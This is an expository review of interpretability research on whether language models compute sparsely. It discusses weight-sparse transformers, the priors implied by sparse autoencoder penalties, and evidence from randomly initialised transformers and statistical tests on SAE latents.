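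Learning theory gives little general reason to expect sparse computation, because under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions with small circuits cannot be learned efficiently from examples of their inputs and outputs. Language models may have an advantage because text often includes intermediate steps, and Danhofer and colleagues point out that a function becomes learnable if there is training data for each of its parts. They cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, internally represented Texas before answering Austin. This computation has two steps, but either step could still be dense.

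### A bias towards simple functions

Networks also seem more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2019) tested this with a small network that takes seven binary inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If random weights were equally likely to produce any of them, the same function would almost never appear twice. Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew random weights ten billion times, and some functions came up repeatedly. These functions were simple, in that a compression algorithm could describe the list of 128 outputs briefly.

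Training seems to inherit this bias. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) compared how often ordinary training arrives at a function with how often random weights that fit the training data produce it. The two probabilities were strongly correlated across several architectures and datasets. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of the bias by changing the scale of the initial weights. Networks with a weaker bias generalised worse when the target function was simple.

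These experiments measure the complexity of a function, not of the computation that produces it. In the experiment with random weights, practically no weight was exactly zero, so all those simple functions came from fully dense networks. For example, a network could copy 1,000 numbers by passing each one straight through, which needs 1,000 nonzero weights per layer. It could also compute the same function by rotating the whole vector in one layer and rotating it back in the next, which needs a million in each. Since dense settings of the weights vastly outnumber sparse ones, a preference for simple functions is not by itself a reason to expect networks to compute them sparsely.

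### How many neurons are inactive

A ReLU neuron with random weights is active on about half of all inputs, but training can make it active on far fewer. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) found that on average 3% of the MLP neurons in the language model T5-Base had nonzero output on a given token, and 6.3% did in an image model. Larger models had a lower percentage of active neurons. But most neurons also became inactive when the models were trained on random labels or random inputs. Random labels contain no sparse structure to discover, so training itself must cause at least some of the inactivity.

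This kind of sparsity largely disappears in most recent language models, which use GELU or another smooth function instead of ReLU, often multiplied by a second linear reading of the stream. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) found that well over 90% of MLP activations were zero in OPT, a family of models with ReLU, but almost none were in Llama and Falcon, which have smooth functions. When they replaced the smooth functions with ReLU and continued training for a while, most activations became zero, with little loss in accuracy. This suggests that the models did not depend much on the small nonzero values. The sparse neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues report concern how few neurons matter to an output, not how many are at zero.

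Some current models are sparse by design. Mixture-of-experts models run only a few blocks of each layer on each token. However, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) note in *Sparse Transformer* that the units inside the chosen blocks are still polysemantic. They tried a stricter rule in a five-layer language model trained on children's stories, keeping only the K most active neurons in each MLP and setting the rest to zero.

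The models lost surprisingly little performance, provided their layers were wider. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and values of K and fitted a formula to their losses. According to the formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. Their main model had 8 active neurons out of 8,192 in each layer and performed about as well as a dense model with 1,024 per layer. Its neurons were also easier to interpret. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could predict whether it would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for the dense model's neurons and 50% for guessing.

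Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron became a mixture of about 150 sparse neurons. This is the kind of compression the superposition hypothesis describes. The experiment shows that a dense layer *can* be a compressed version of a sparse one, but not that the layers of ordinary language models are.

### Training with almost all weights at zero

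In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the weights themselves sparse. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The models started dense and gradually became sparser, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. At most locations in the network, they also set all but the largest quarter of activations to zero.

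In a forum post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains why weight sparsity is attractive despite its drawbacks. If most weights are zero, the interactions between neurons must be sparse, and there are no interference weights to sort out.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. Each circuit's nodes were individual neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An optimisation procedure learned which nodes to turn off by minimising the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on. Nodes that were turned off were fixed at their average activation over the training data. The edges were the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

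These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same task loss from dense models that were equally good at predicting text. Some were small enough to understand completely, such as the circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

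Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This hints that ordinary networks use a similar method, though two different methods could share this weakness.

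Later work has made these circuits look less impressive. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models on three language tasks, although on one of them only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. But Drori also used the pruning procedure to find a circuit for a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

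Drori found other signs that pruning can create a mechanism instead of revealing one. Some nodes played a different role in the pruned circuit than in the full model. In another test, Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time. Drori attributes these problems to pruning, not to sparse training. The choice of ablation may also have contributed. Drori set ablated nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which Drori thinks might have given more faithful but larger circuits. Either way, the sixteenfold difference is a result about what pruning can find, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a method that rules out unfaithful circuits.

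In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual MLP weights without pruning. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule passed only if restoring the weight just where the rule applied recovered at least three-quarters of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than a quarter. The rule also had to hold on new text and apply to no more than half of all positions.

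By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from a model by Gao and colleagues were interpretable. The figure was 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori had trained on simple stories and 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. Sparse training therefore makes a larger share of weights interpretable, but most of those that remain still don't have a short description.

### Does capability depend on density?

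Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train as equally capable dense models, and they could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes that as a challenge. One explanation for the difficulty is that ordinary networks are good because they compute densely, in which case a sparse explanation of them would leave out something important. The alternative is that sparse networks can do the same things but are hard to train and badly suited to current hardware.

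Some evidence supports the first explanation. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and made more of them zero, the models became worse at predicting text. They found that even their sparse models spread some concepts over several nodes that also did other things, and they suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful.

The one-layer transformer that Turner and colleagues studied also looks dense. They rewrote its 2.9 million weights as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The features came from a transcoder, so one might hope to find sparsity in this basis. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, but still left about 50 million virtual weights for a tiny model. When they kept only 1%, roughly the number of weights in the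 original, performance was much worse. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights improved predictions on average.

Turner and colleagues leave open whether the model is less dense in another basis. They suspect that a better basis exists, perhaps one that groups tokens by language or part of speech. Their estimates depend heavily on how much of the model one wants to explain. Keeping about 2.4% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit from helpful ones, while preserving 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates don't account for the effects of removing many weights together.

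Much of the inefficiency of sparse training, on the other hand, comes from the hardware and the training procedure rather than from what networks need in order to compute. Graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for this are about 16 times as fast as everything else on the chip. Gao and colleagues mostly couldn't take advantage of the zeros during training, and their procedure also left many neurons permanently inactive.

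As a rough calculation, suppose compute is proportional to the total number of weights. A sparse model that takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense one then has 100 to 1,000 times as many weights. If only one in a thousand of them is nonzero, the sparse model has 10% to 100% as many nonzero weights as the dense one. On these assumptions, the sparse model doesn't need more nonzero weights than the dense one, but it does need many more possible positions for them.

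The experiments on size are consistent with this. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and more interpretable. A larger model allows more arrangements of those weights, and the arrangement can itself store information. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found that widening a layer could make up for having fewer active neurons.

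The two explanations are therefore compatible. A network of fixed size does better if it uses all its weights, and ordinary training does not favor leaving any unused. A much larger network can reach the same performance sparsely. We would expect this if dense networks were compressed versions of larger sparse ones, but also if the two kinds of network solved the same problems in unrelated ways.

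Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to tell these possibilities apart by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents some of the same things as its sparse partner, but they don't establish that it computes them with equally few connections.

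## What a sparsity penalty assumes

When a dense network has no sparse counterpart trained for the purpose, researchers usually look for sparse structure by training an SAE on the network's activations. The sparsity then comes from the SAE's penalty, and choosing a penalty amounts to choosing a probability distribution for the features. If that distribution is wrong, the SAE can produce a sparse description that has little to do with the network.

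### The prior behind the L1 penalty

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, work out the distribution behind each common kind of SAE. Leave aside the constant offset and suppose that an activation vector x is a sum of dictionary directions, x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every dimension. Suppose also that each latent independently follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If b is the average absolute size of a latent, then

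p(x | f) ∝ exp(−‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

p(f) ∝ exp(−‖f‖₁ / b)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of the latents given x is proportional to the product of these two expressions. Taking the negative logarithm of the product and multiplying by 2σ² gives

‖x − x̂‖² + (2σ²/b)‖f‖₁

This is the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²/b, so minimising the loss finds the most probable latents under this noise and prior. ReLU latents cannot be negative, so they follow only the right half of the distribution, but the derivation is the same.

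A Laplace prior is an odd way to express a belief in sparsity. It is a continuous distribution, so a value drawn from it is almost never exactly zero. Taken literally, the prior therefore implies that every feature is active on every input. Even values close to zero are uncommon, with only about one in ten smaller than a tenth of the average size.

The zeros come from reporting the single most probable set of latents. The Laplace density has a corner at zero, so the peak of the combined distribution often lies exactly at zero even though its average does not. When an L1 autoencoder sets a latent to zero, zero is the latent's most probable value, which is weaker than saying that the feature is probably absent.

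A spike-and-slab prior expresses the belief directly. Each latent is exactly zero with probability 1 − q (the spike) and otherwise takes a value from a broad distribution (the slab). The probability that a particular set of k latents out of m is active is qᵏ(1 − q)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, so each extra active latent multiplies the probability by q/(1 − q), which is 1/99 when q is 0.01. On a logarithmic scale, this is a fixed penalty per active latent, regardless of the latent's size. With a flat slab, it gives the L0 penalty, which JumpReLU autoencoders use.

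TopK makes the stronger assumption that every token has exactly k active latents. With 1,000 latents and q = 0.01, the spike-and-slab prior expects ten active latents, but the number is usually between 4 and 16. TopK with k = 10 assigns zero probability to any other number, whether the token is the first word of a text or the last word of a long argument. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token across a batch. According to Lubana and colleagues, both rules also treat every set of active latents of a given size as equally likely, so they don't account for features that tend to occur together.

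### One large coefficient or a hundred small ones

The effect of an L1 penalty is easiest to see with an orthonormal dictionary, in which the directions are at right angles and have length one, and there are as many of them as dimensions. Write cᵢ for the inner product of x and dᵢ. The squared error is then the sum of (cᵢ − fᵢ)², so we can choose each latent separately by minimising

(c − f)² + λ|f|

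For positive f, the slope of this expression is −2(c − f) + λ, which is zero at f = c − λ/2. If c is between 0 and λ/2, that value is negative and the best choice is f = 0. Negative coefficients work the same way, so the general solution is

f = sign(c) · max(|c| − λ/2, 0)

This operation, called soft thresholding, sets every coefficient below λ/2 to zero and moves the others towards zero by λ/2. The second effect is the shrinkage seen in L1 autoencoders.

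An activation vector with a single coefficient of 1 has the same total squared size as one with a hundred coefficients of 0.1, since 100 × 0.01 = 1. A threshold of 0.2 shrinks the single coefficient to 0.8, for a squared error of 0.04, but it sets all hundred smaller coefficients to zero, for a squared error of 1.

Removing the shrinkage does not help the second vector. An L0 penalty keeps a coefficient at full size if c² is greater than λ and otherwise sets it to zero, so with λ = 0.04 it reproduces the first vector perfectly and still deletes the second. TopK with k = 10 keeps ten of the second vector's hundred coefficients, chosen arbitrarily, and therefore a tenth of its squared size. A penalty on the sum of the *squared* latents, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, treats the two vectors alike because it divides every coefficient by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.25, the coefficient of 1 becomes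 0.8, each coefficient of 0.1 becomes 0.08, and both vectors have a squared error of 0.04.

Deleting small coefficients is sensible if they are mostly noise. But activations contain no measurement noise, since a computer can reproduce them exactly. The noise term in the derivation stands for whatever the dictionary leaves out, and the network may well use some of that. For example, a neuron in the next layer with a weight of 1 on the large coefficient would receive an input of 1 from the first vector. A neuron with a weight of 0.1 on each of the hundred directions would receive the same total input from the second vector.

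An SAE can partly avoid this problem because it learns its dictionary. If the hundred coefficients always rise and fall together, training can add one direction for the whole pattern, and the second vector then has a single coefficient of 1. If they vary independently, no single direction can replace them. The penalty therefore assumes both that most coefficients are small and that the small ones can be ignored even when taken together.

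### When a sparse method finds the right answer

If activations are sparse, we can guarantee under some conditions that each has only one sparse explanation. Suppose every activation vector x is a weighted sum of at most k directions from a known dictionary, and that two sets of latents, f and g, each with at most k nonzero entries, both produce x. Then f − g has at most 2k nonzero entries, and the directions weighted by those entries sum to zero. If every set of 2k directions in the dictionary is linearly independent, f and g must be equal, so x has only one sparse explanation.

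Practical methods need the somewhat stronger condition that no small set of directions comes close to cancelling, which means the directions must not be too similar. Random directions meet this condition if there are about k log(N/k) dimensions for N features, k of which are active. This is the width mentioned earlier for methods that search for the sparsest set. Ignoring constants, 200 dimensions are enough to identify which 32 of 16,000 features are active. The guarantee does not apply to activations that aren't sparse.

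An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, which requires varied data. If two features always occur together in a fixed ratio, the data can't separate them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if the data are varied enough, the sparse dictionary is unique apart from the order of its directions. Any smaller dictionary that reproduces the same activations exactly must use at least twice as many directions on some input. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature will still recover the most common ones, if the data meet some conditions and the number of active latents is right.

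Peng and colleagues tested what this implies on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. That allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is far closer than chance but not identical. About 70% of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. Between autoencoders trained on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. The results are evidence against the view that SAE directions are arbitrary. They are weaker evidence that the embedding models are built from sparse features, because all the autoencoders are built to use few latents at a time, and this shared bias could produce some of the agreement.

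In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0, the average number of latents active per input, has a correct value, although researchers often treat it as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. In one experiment, they generated data from five features at right angles to each other, with two active on average and one that tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. When they started another with an L0 of 1.8 from the correct solution, training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the direction of the feature they were correlated with.

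Mixing reduces reconstruction error because a latent that includes part of a frequently co-occurring feature can represent two features while counting as only one active latent. In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 5. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with exactly the right directions and the same L0, so a researcher choosing between them on sparsity and reconstruction would have picked the one with the wrong directions.

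Too high an L0 also led to mixing, but many latents were still correct, whereas too low an L0 affected all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for the L0 at which the dictionary directions overlap least, which matched the true value in their synthetic data. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, this L0 agreed with the one at which latents were most useful for classifying text. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. This supports a weaker sparsity penalty, but the method assumes that activations are sums of sparse features and doesn't test whether they are.

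### What an encoder can do in one step

The guarantees above apply to methods that search for the best latents separately for each input. An SAE instead computes its latents with one linear map followed by one nonlinear function, and training has to find one setting of that map that works for all inputs. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

To see where the gap comes from, suppose three features share a plane, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2, and exactly one is active at a time, with any positive strength. Every activation vector then lies on one of three rays, which identifies the active feature. A latent for the third feature would compute ReLU(w·x + b). For it to stay at zero on the first two rays at every strength, w·d₁, w·d₂ and b must all be zero or negative. But d₃ is a positive multiple of d₁ + d₂, so w·d₃ is also zero or negative,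 and the latent never activates.

Minimizing the L1 norm easily finds the right feature. Describing d₃ with the other two directions gives an L1 norm of 2/√2, or about 1.41, while describing it with its own latent gives 1. A TopK encoder with k = 1 also succeeds, because it keeps only the latent with the highest reading, which is d₃'s latent for inputs on d₃'s ray.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this for encoders that apply the nonlinear function to each latent separately. If at least two of N features can be active at once and the activations have fewer than N dimensions, such an encoder cannot recover all the sparse combinations, even when a search could find them. They also compared an SAE with sparse coding, which searches for each input's latents, on synthetic data with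 16 features in eight dimensions and three active at a time. Sparse coding matched the true latents over 10% better than the SAE. The researchers did not test TopK or JumpReLU.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three kinds of encoder on activations from GPT-2 small. A language model then described the resulting latents and used the descriptions to predict when each would be active. The median score was 0.83 for an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both an ordinary SAE and a method that searches for a sparse code for each input. A better encoder can evidently make latents more interpretable. The search is more exact but didn't improve on the ordinary SAE, which they suspect was due to poor training.

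A weak encoder also has an advantage, because a powerful one could find features that the neurons in the next layer cannot use. Those neurons read the stream with only a single linear map and a nonlinear function. O'Neill and colleagues reply that restricting the encoder to one step is too strict, since activations are the product of many layers of computation. Those layers could put complicated features into the stream, but this doesn't explain how the next layer would read them.

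### Letting the data decide how sparse they are

With all these methods, the researcher chooses a degree of sparsity, or a penalty that leads to one, before looking at the data. Giannone and colleagues left the degree of sparsity open in their work on economics. They used linear regression with a spike-and-slab prior on the coefficients and a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on the inclusion probability q. A separate parameter controlled the typical size of the nonzero coefficients. This matters because a model with many predictors will overfit unless its coefficients are small. If the coefficients can't be shrunk, the only remedy is to leave predictors out, and the result will look sparse almost automatically.

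Giannone and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data with 100 predictors and 200 observations, in which 5, 10 or all 100 predictors mattered. The estimates of q were close to the truth unless the predictors explained very little of the outcome. By comparison, the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, was reasonably accurate when few predictors mattered and together explained a lot. When all 100 mattered, it greatly overstated the sparsity, for the same reason that soft thresholding deletes a hundred small coefficients. They set the lasso's penalty by a theoretical formula, and a different penalty would have kept a different number of predictors.

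They then applied their method to six well-known datasets:

| Outcome to predict | Possible predictors | Share of predictors favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | Very low |
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | About 23% |
| Monthly returns of US stocks | 144 | Intermediate |
| Economic growth of countries | 60 | Near 100% |
| US court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | Near 100% |
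| Return on US shares over Treasury bills | 16 | Little information |

Only the murder data clearly favoured very few predictors. For industrial production, a share of 23% means about 30 predictors, but the data did not show which 30. Many different sets did about equally well, and no predictor was consistently left out. Models restricted to five or ten predictors generally made worse forecasts, except on the murder data. When Giannone and colleagues looked only at low values of q, some predictors stood out more clearly and others dropped out. A researcher who had assumed sparsity from the start would have seen the same pattern and could easily have mistaken it for a discovery.

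The method can also err in the other direction and give too dense an estimate. This can happen when a few predictors matter and are closely correlated with many that don't, because a combination of the irrelevant ones can stand in for the relevant ones. Economic data also have fewer observations and more noise than activations, so the six results don't show how sparse a language model is. They do show that a sparse method's output cannot be used to measure sparsity. Statisticians who defend a "bet on sparsity" do so for other reasons.

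An equivalent test on activations would use dictionary directions as the predictors and would not fix q in advance, so the most probable description could use anything from a few latents to all of them. Like the economic version, it would need a separate parameter for the size of the latents, so that many small ones are a viable alternative to a few large ones.

Testing whether a network's latents are sparse would be harder than testing whether regression coefficients are. In the regression simulations, 200 observations shared one set of coefficients, but every activation vector has its own latents. With thousands of directions, there are more latents to estimate than numbers in the vector, so researchers can't tell from a single vector whether its latents are sparse. They would have to compare how much probability sparse and dense models assign to new activations, after checking that the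 method recognises dense synthetic data. They would also need to learn a separate dictionary under each assumption, because training with a sparsity penalty already selects directions that allow sparse descriptions.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an autoencoder called VAEase, which adds noise to its latents and learns how much to add to each one for each input. Latents that aren't needed to reconstruct an input fill with noise, and the model switches them off. No one has to choose a sparsity coefficient. On 512-dimensional activations from a Pythia language model, VAEase used 22.5 latents on average, compared with 38.2 for an L1 autoencoder and 30 for TopK, and had a lower reconstruction error than both.

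This suggests that those activations have shorter descriptions than ordinary SAEs find. But VAEase gives a single count, which doesn't show how well the data rule out denser alternatives. Lu and colleagues' synthetic tests also used only sparse data, with at most ten of 100 dimensions in use, so it is unclear whether VAEase would detect density. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) chooses the sparsity of an SAE by minimising description length, but demonstrates this on images of handwritten digits. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a probabilistic SAE on a small language model, but sets the number of active latents at 256 in advance. None of these papers runs the test that Giannone and colleagues ran.

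### Concepts with the wrong shape

Even with the right number of latents, an encoder can miss a concept if it cannot respond to the concept's shape. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) studies the region of activation space in which each latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. With TopK, a latent is active only if it is among the k largest, so the regions can have more complicated shapes, but they depend mainly on the direction of the activation vector. TopK also gives every concept the same number of latents, however many dimensions the concept takes up.

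Hindupur and colleagues tested the effect of the boundary on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. A straight line could cut off the clusters far from the origin, but not those near it. They used the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well single latents matched a cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but never more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK latents did moderately badly on both.

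In a second experiment, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small k suited them all. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents for the clusters with more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder, SpaDE, that measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned reference points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane, and it matched parts of speech perfectly in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. SpaDE has its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues don't present it as the best choice in general. They tested only mutually exclusive concepts, which suit a distance-based encoder. They also chose the categories themselves, so a perfect score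 shows that an encoder can isolate a category but doesn't show that the network uses it. Still, when an SAE has no latent for a concept, the reason may be the encoder rather than the network.

### Treating each token separately

An SAE's loss is a sum over tokens, and adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Lubana and colleagues point out that, under the resulting prior, the latents at each token are independent of those at every other token, and L0 has the same distribution throughout a text. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) makes the same argument about neighbouring parts of an image.

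Language model activations look very different from this. Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at each position in two models, which is roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary, and found that it rose steadily through the text. Activations were also strongly correlated over time, and the preceding 500 tokens predicted up to 80% of the variance at a token. Intrinsic dimension is only a rough guide to how many features are active, but it doesn't support using the same number of features at every position, as TopK does.

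Despite the prior, an SAE latent can stay active for a whole paragraph if that reduces the error. A problem arises when too few latents can be active at once. Any fixed set of k latents can describe only a flat region of k dimensions. If the activations around some point vary in more than k dimensions, an accurate SAE has to use several sets of latents to cover them, so two nearly identical activations can end up with different latents. Lubana and colleagues suggest that this contributes to feature splitting.

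Temporal Feature Analysis divides each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part, and applies the sparsity prior only to the new part. On 50 synthetic stories with clear boundaries between events, the codes for the predictable part were much more similar within an event than across events, while ordinary SAE codes showed little similarity either way. A method designed to extract slowly changing information could be expected to do well on this test, and the result doesn't establish that the model makes the same division.

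The predictable part uses about 2,000 of roughly 10,000 dictionary directions, but its effective rank is only 20 to 30, meaning that it varies in only that many independent ways. Counting its active latents would therefore make it look far more complicated than it is. It makes up about three-quarters or more of the length of the reconstructed vectors, although the sparse part explains most of their variance.

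A BatchTopK autoencoder assumes that everything in an activation is sparse and independent of the preceding text, while Temporal Feature Analysis assumes this only of the part that can't be predicted from that text. Both had a normalised reconstruction error of 0.139 on web text, so reconstruction error alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

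## Whether sparse features show that the network computes sparsely

In SAEs trained on language models, a few dozen latents per token usually reproduce most of an activation, and a short description fits many of the latents. Both results would be unsurprising if the network computed with sparse features, but they are evidence of sparse computation only if they would be less likely without it.

Suppose an SAE gets good scores on 90% of networks that compute sparsely and on 85% of networks that don't. By Bayes' rule, someone who gives sparse computation a probability of 50% should raise it to only 51% after seeing a good score. If the second figure were 10%, the probability would rise to 90%. The value of the evidence therefore depends on how often SAEs get good scores on networks that don't compute sparsely.

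### Transformers with random weights

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing from text, and its weight matrices are dense. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of such networks. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and made four altered versions of each:

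- every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance
- the same replacement, except for the matrices that encode input tokens and produce output scores
- the model's own weights from before training
- a control with trained weights, in which each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs

To measure interpretability, Heap and colleagues tested whether a language model's description of each latent could be used to identify the tokens that activated it in other texts. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Trained and randomised models were also generally closer to each other in reconstruction accuracy than either was to the control. Results were similar when they trained SAEs on ten times as much data for two of the smaller models.

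The scores differed more in small models. Heap and colleagues found relatively low interpretability for the randomised versions of Pythia-70M, and *Towards Monosemanticity* had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Useful chess concepts aren't necessarily rare, so the sparsity of the data may help less with chess than with text.

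A better way to tell the networks apart is to measure how many different tokens activate each latent. Heap and colleagues did this with the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is low if the latent responds to only one or two. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it tended to be lower and did not rise. Many latents in the random models responded to a single word, such as "papers", which makes them easy to describe. Others responded to many tokens, but their descriptions were mostly poor. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had an accurate description.

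Average scores don't capture this difference, because a latent for one word can score as well as a latent for an abstract idea. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average scores don't establish that an SAE has found anything the network learned. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in untrained ones.

Random networks could look sparse because they preserve the sparsity of their input. If an input vector is x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

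Wx = (WD)z

If a layer's input is Dz, where D is a dictionary of features and z is sparse, multiplying it by a weight matrix W gives WDz. The same sparse z then describes the output, with WD as the new dictionary, so even random weights can preserve sparsity in the input. Random networks could also create apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure, through a random two-layer MLP. Sparse autoencoders could describe the outputs almost as sparsely as those the MLP produced from sparse inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or creating sparsity matters more in transformers.

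### Sparse text and dense computation

If sparsity in the text is enough to produce good latents in a random network, it could also produce them in a trained network that computes densely. Suppose a shop uses a network to calculate postage. The early layers look up a product's length, width, height and weight, and the later layers calculate the postage from those four numbers. The shop sells 1,000 products, so the activations between the two stages fall into 1,000 clusters. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 could give every product its own latent, such as "kettle" or "bicycle".

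These latents would be sparse and easy to describe, and they would reconstruct the activations accurately. The SAE would have found the sparse causes of the data, but the later layers have no variable for kettles. They use the same four numbers for every product, so their computation is dense in the variables they use.

Unlike this network, a language model does many unrelated things. When it continues a recipe, it probably makes little use of the variables that handle Latin grammar or legal citations. Even if it computes densely within each task, few of its variables may matter at any one time. An SAE also has to share a limited number of latents among all these tasks, so it may do better with four latents for measurements than with 1,000 for products. The variety of tasks is a good reason to expect some sparsity in language models, but it doesn't establish that SAE latents divide up each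 task the way the model does.

Statistical tests on latents can rule out coincidences without settling whether the network computes sparsely. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested which latents in Pythia-70M are related to whether a film review is positive or negative. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any label by chance. Enkhbayar therefore took the 512 most active latents and generated an artificial copy of each, called a knockoff. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real latents but are generated without using the labels.

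A regression then predicted the label from the latents and the knockoffs together. For each latent j, Enkhbayar calculated

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the coefficient of the latent and β̃ⱼ is that of its knockoff. A latent with no relation to the label is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative values estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The test selected 129 latents, or 25%, at a target false discovery rate of 10%, which means that about 13 of them should be false discoveries.

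The test can't support Enkhbayar's description of the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, because a latent for French text or past-tense verbs could be genuine and have nothing to do with sentiment. The error guarantee also requires an accurate model of the latents' distribution, and Enkhbayar used a Gaussian one, although latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. Most importantly, the labels describe the text, so a "kettle" latent in the postage network would easily pass a knockoff test for kitchen products.

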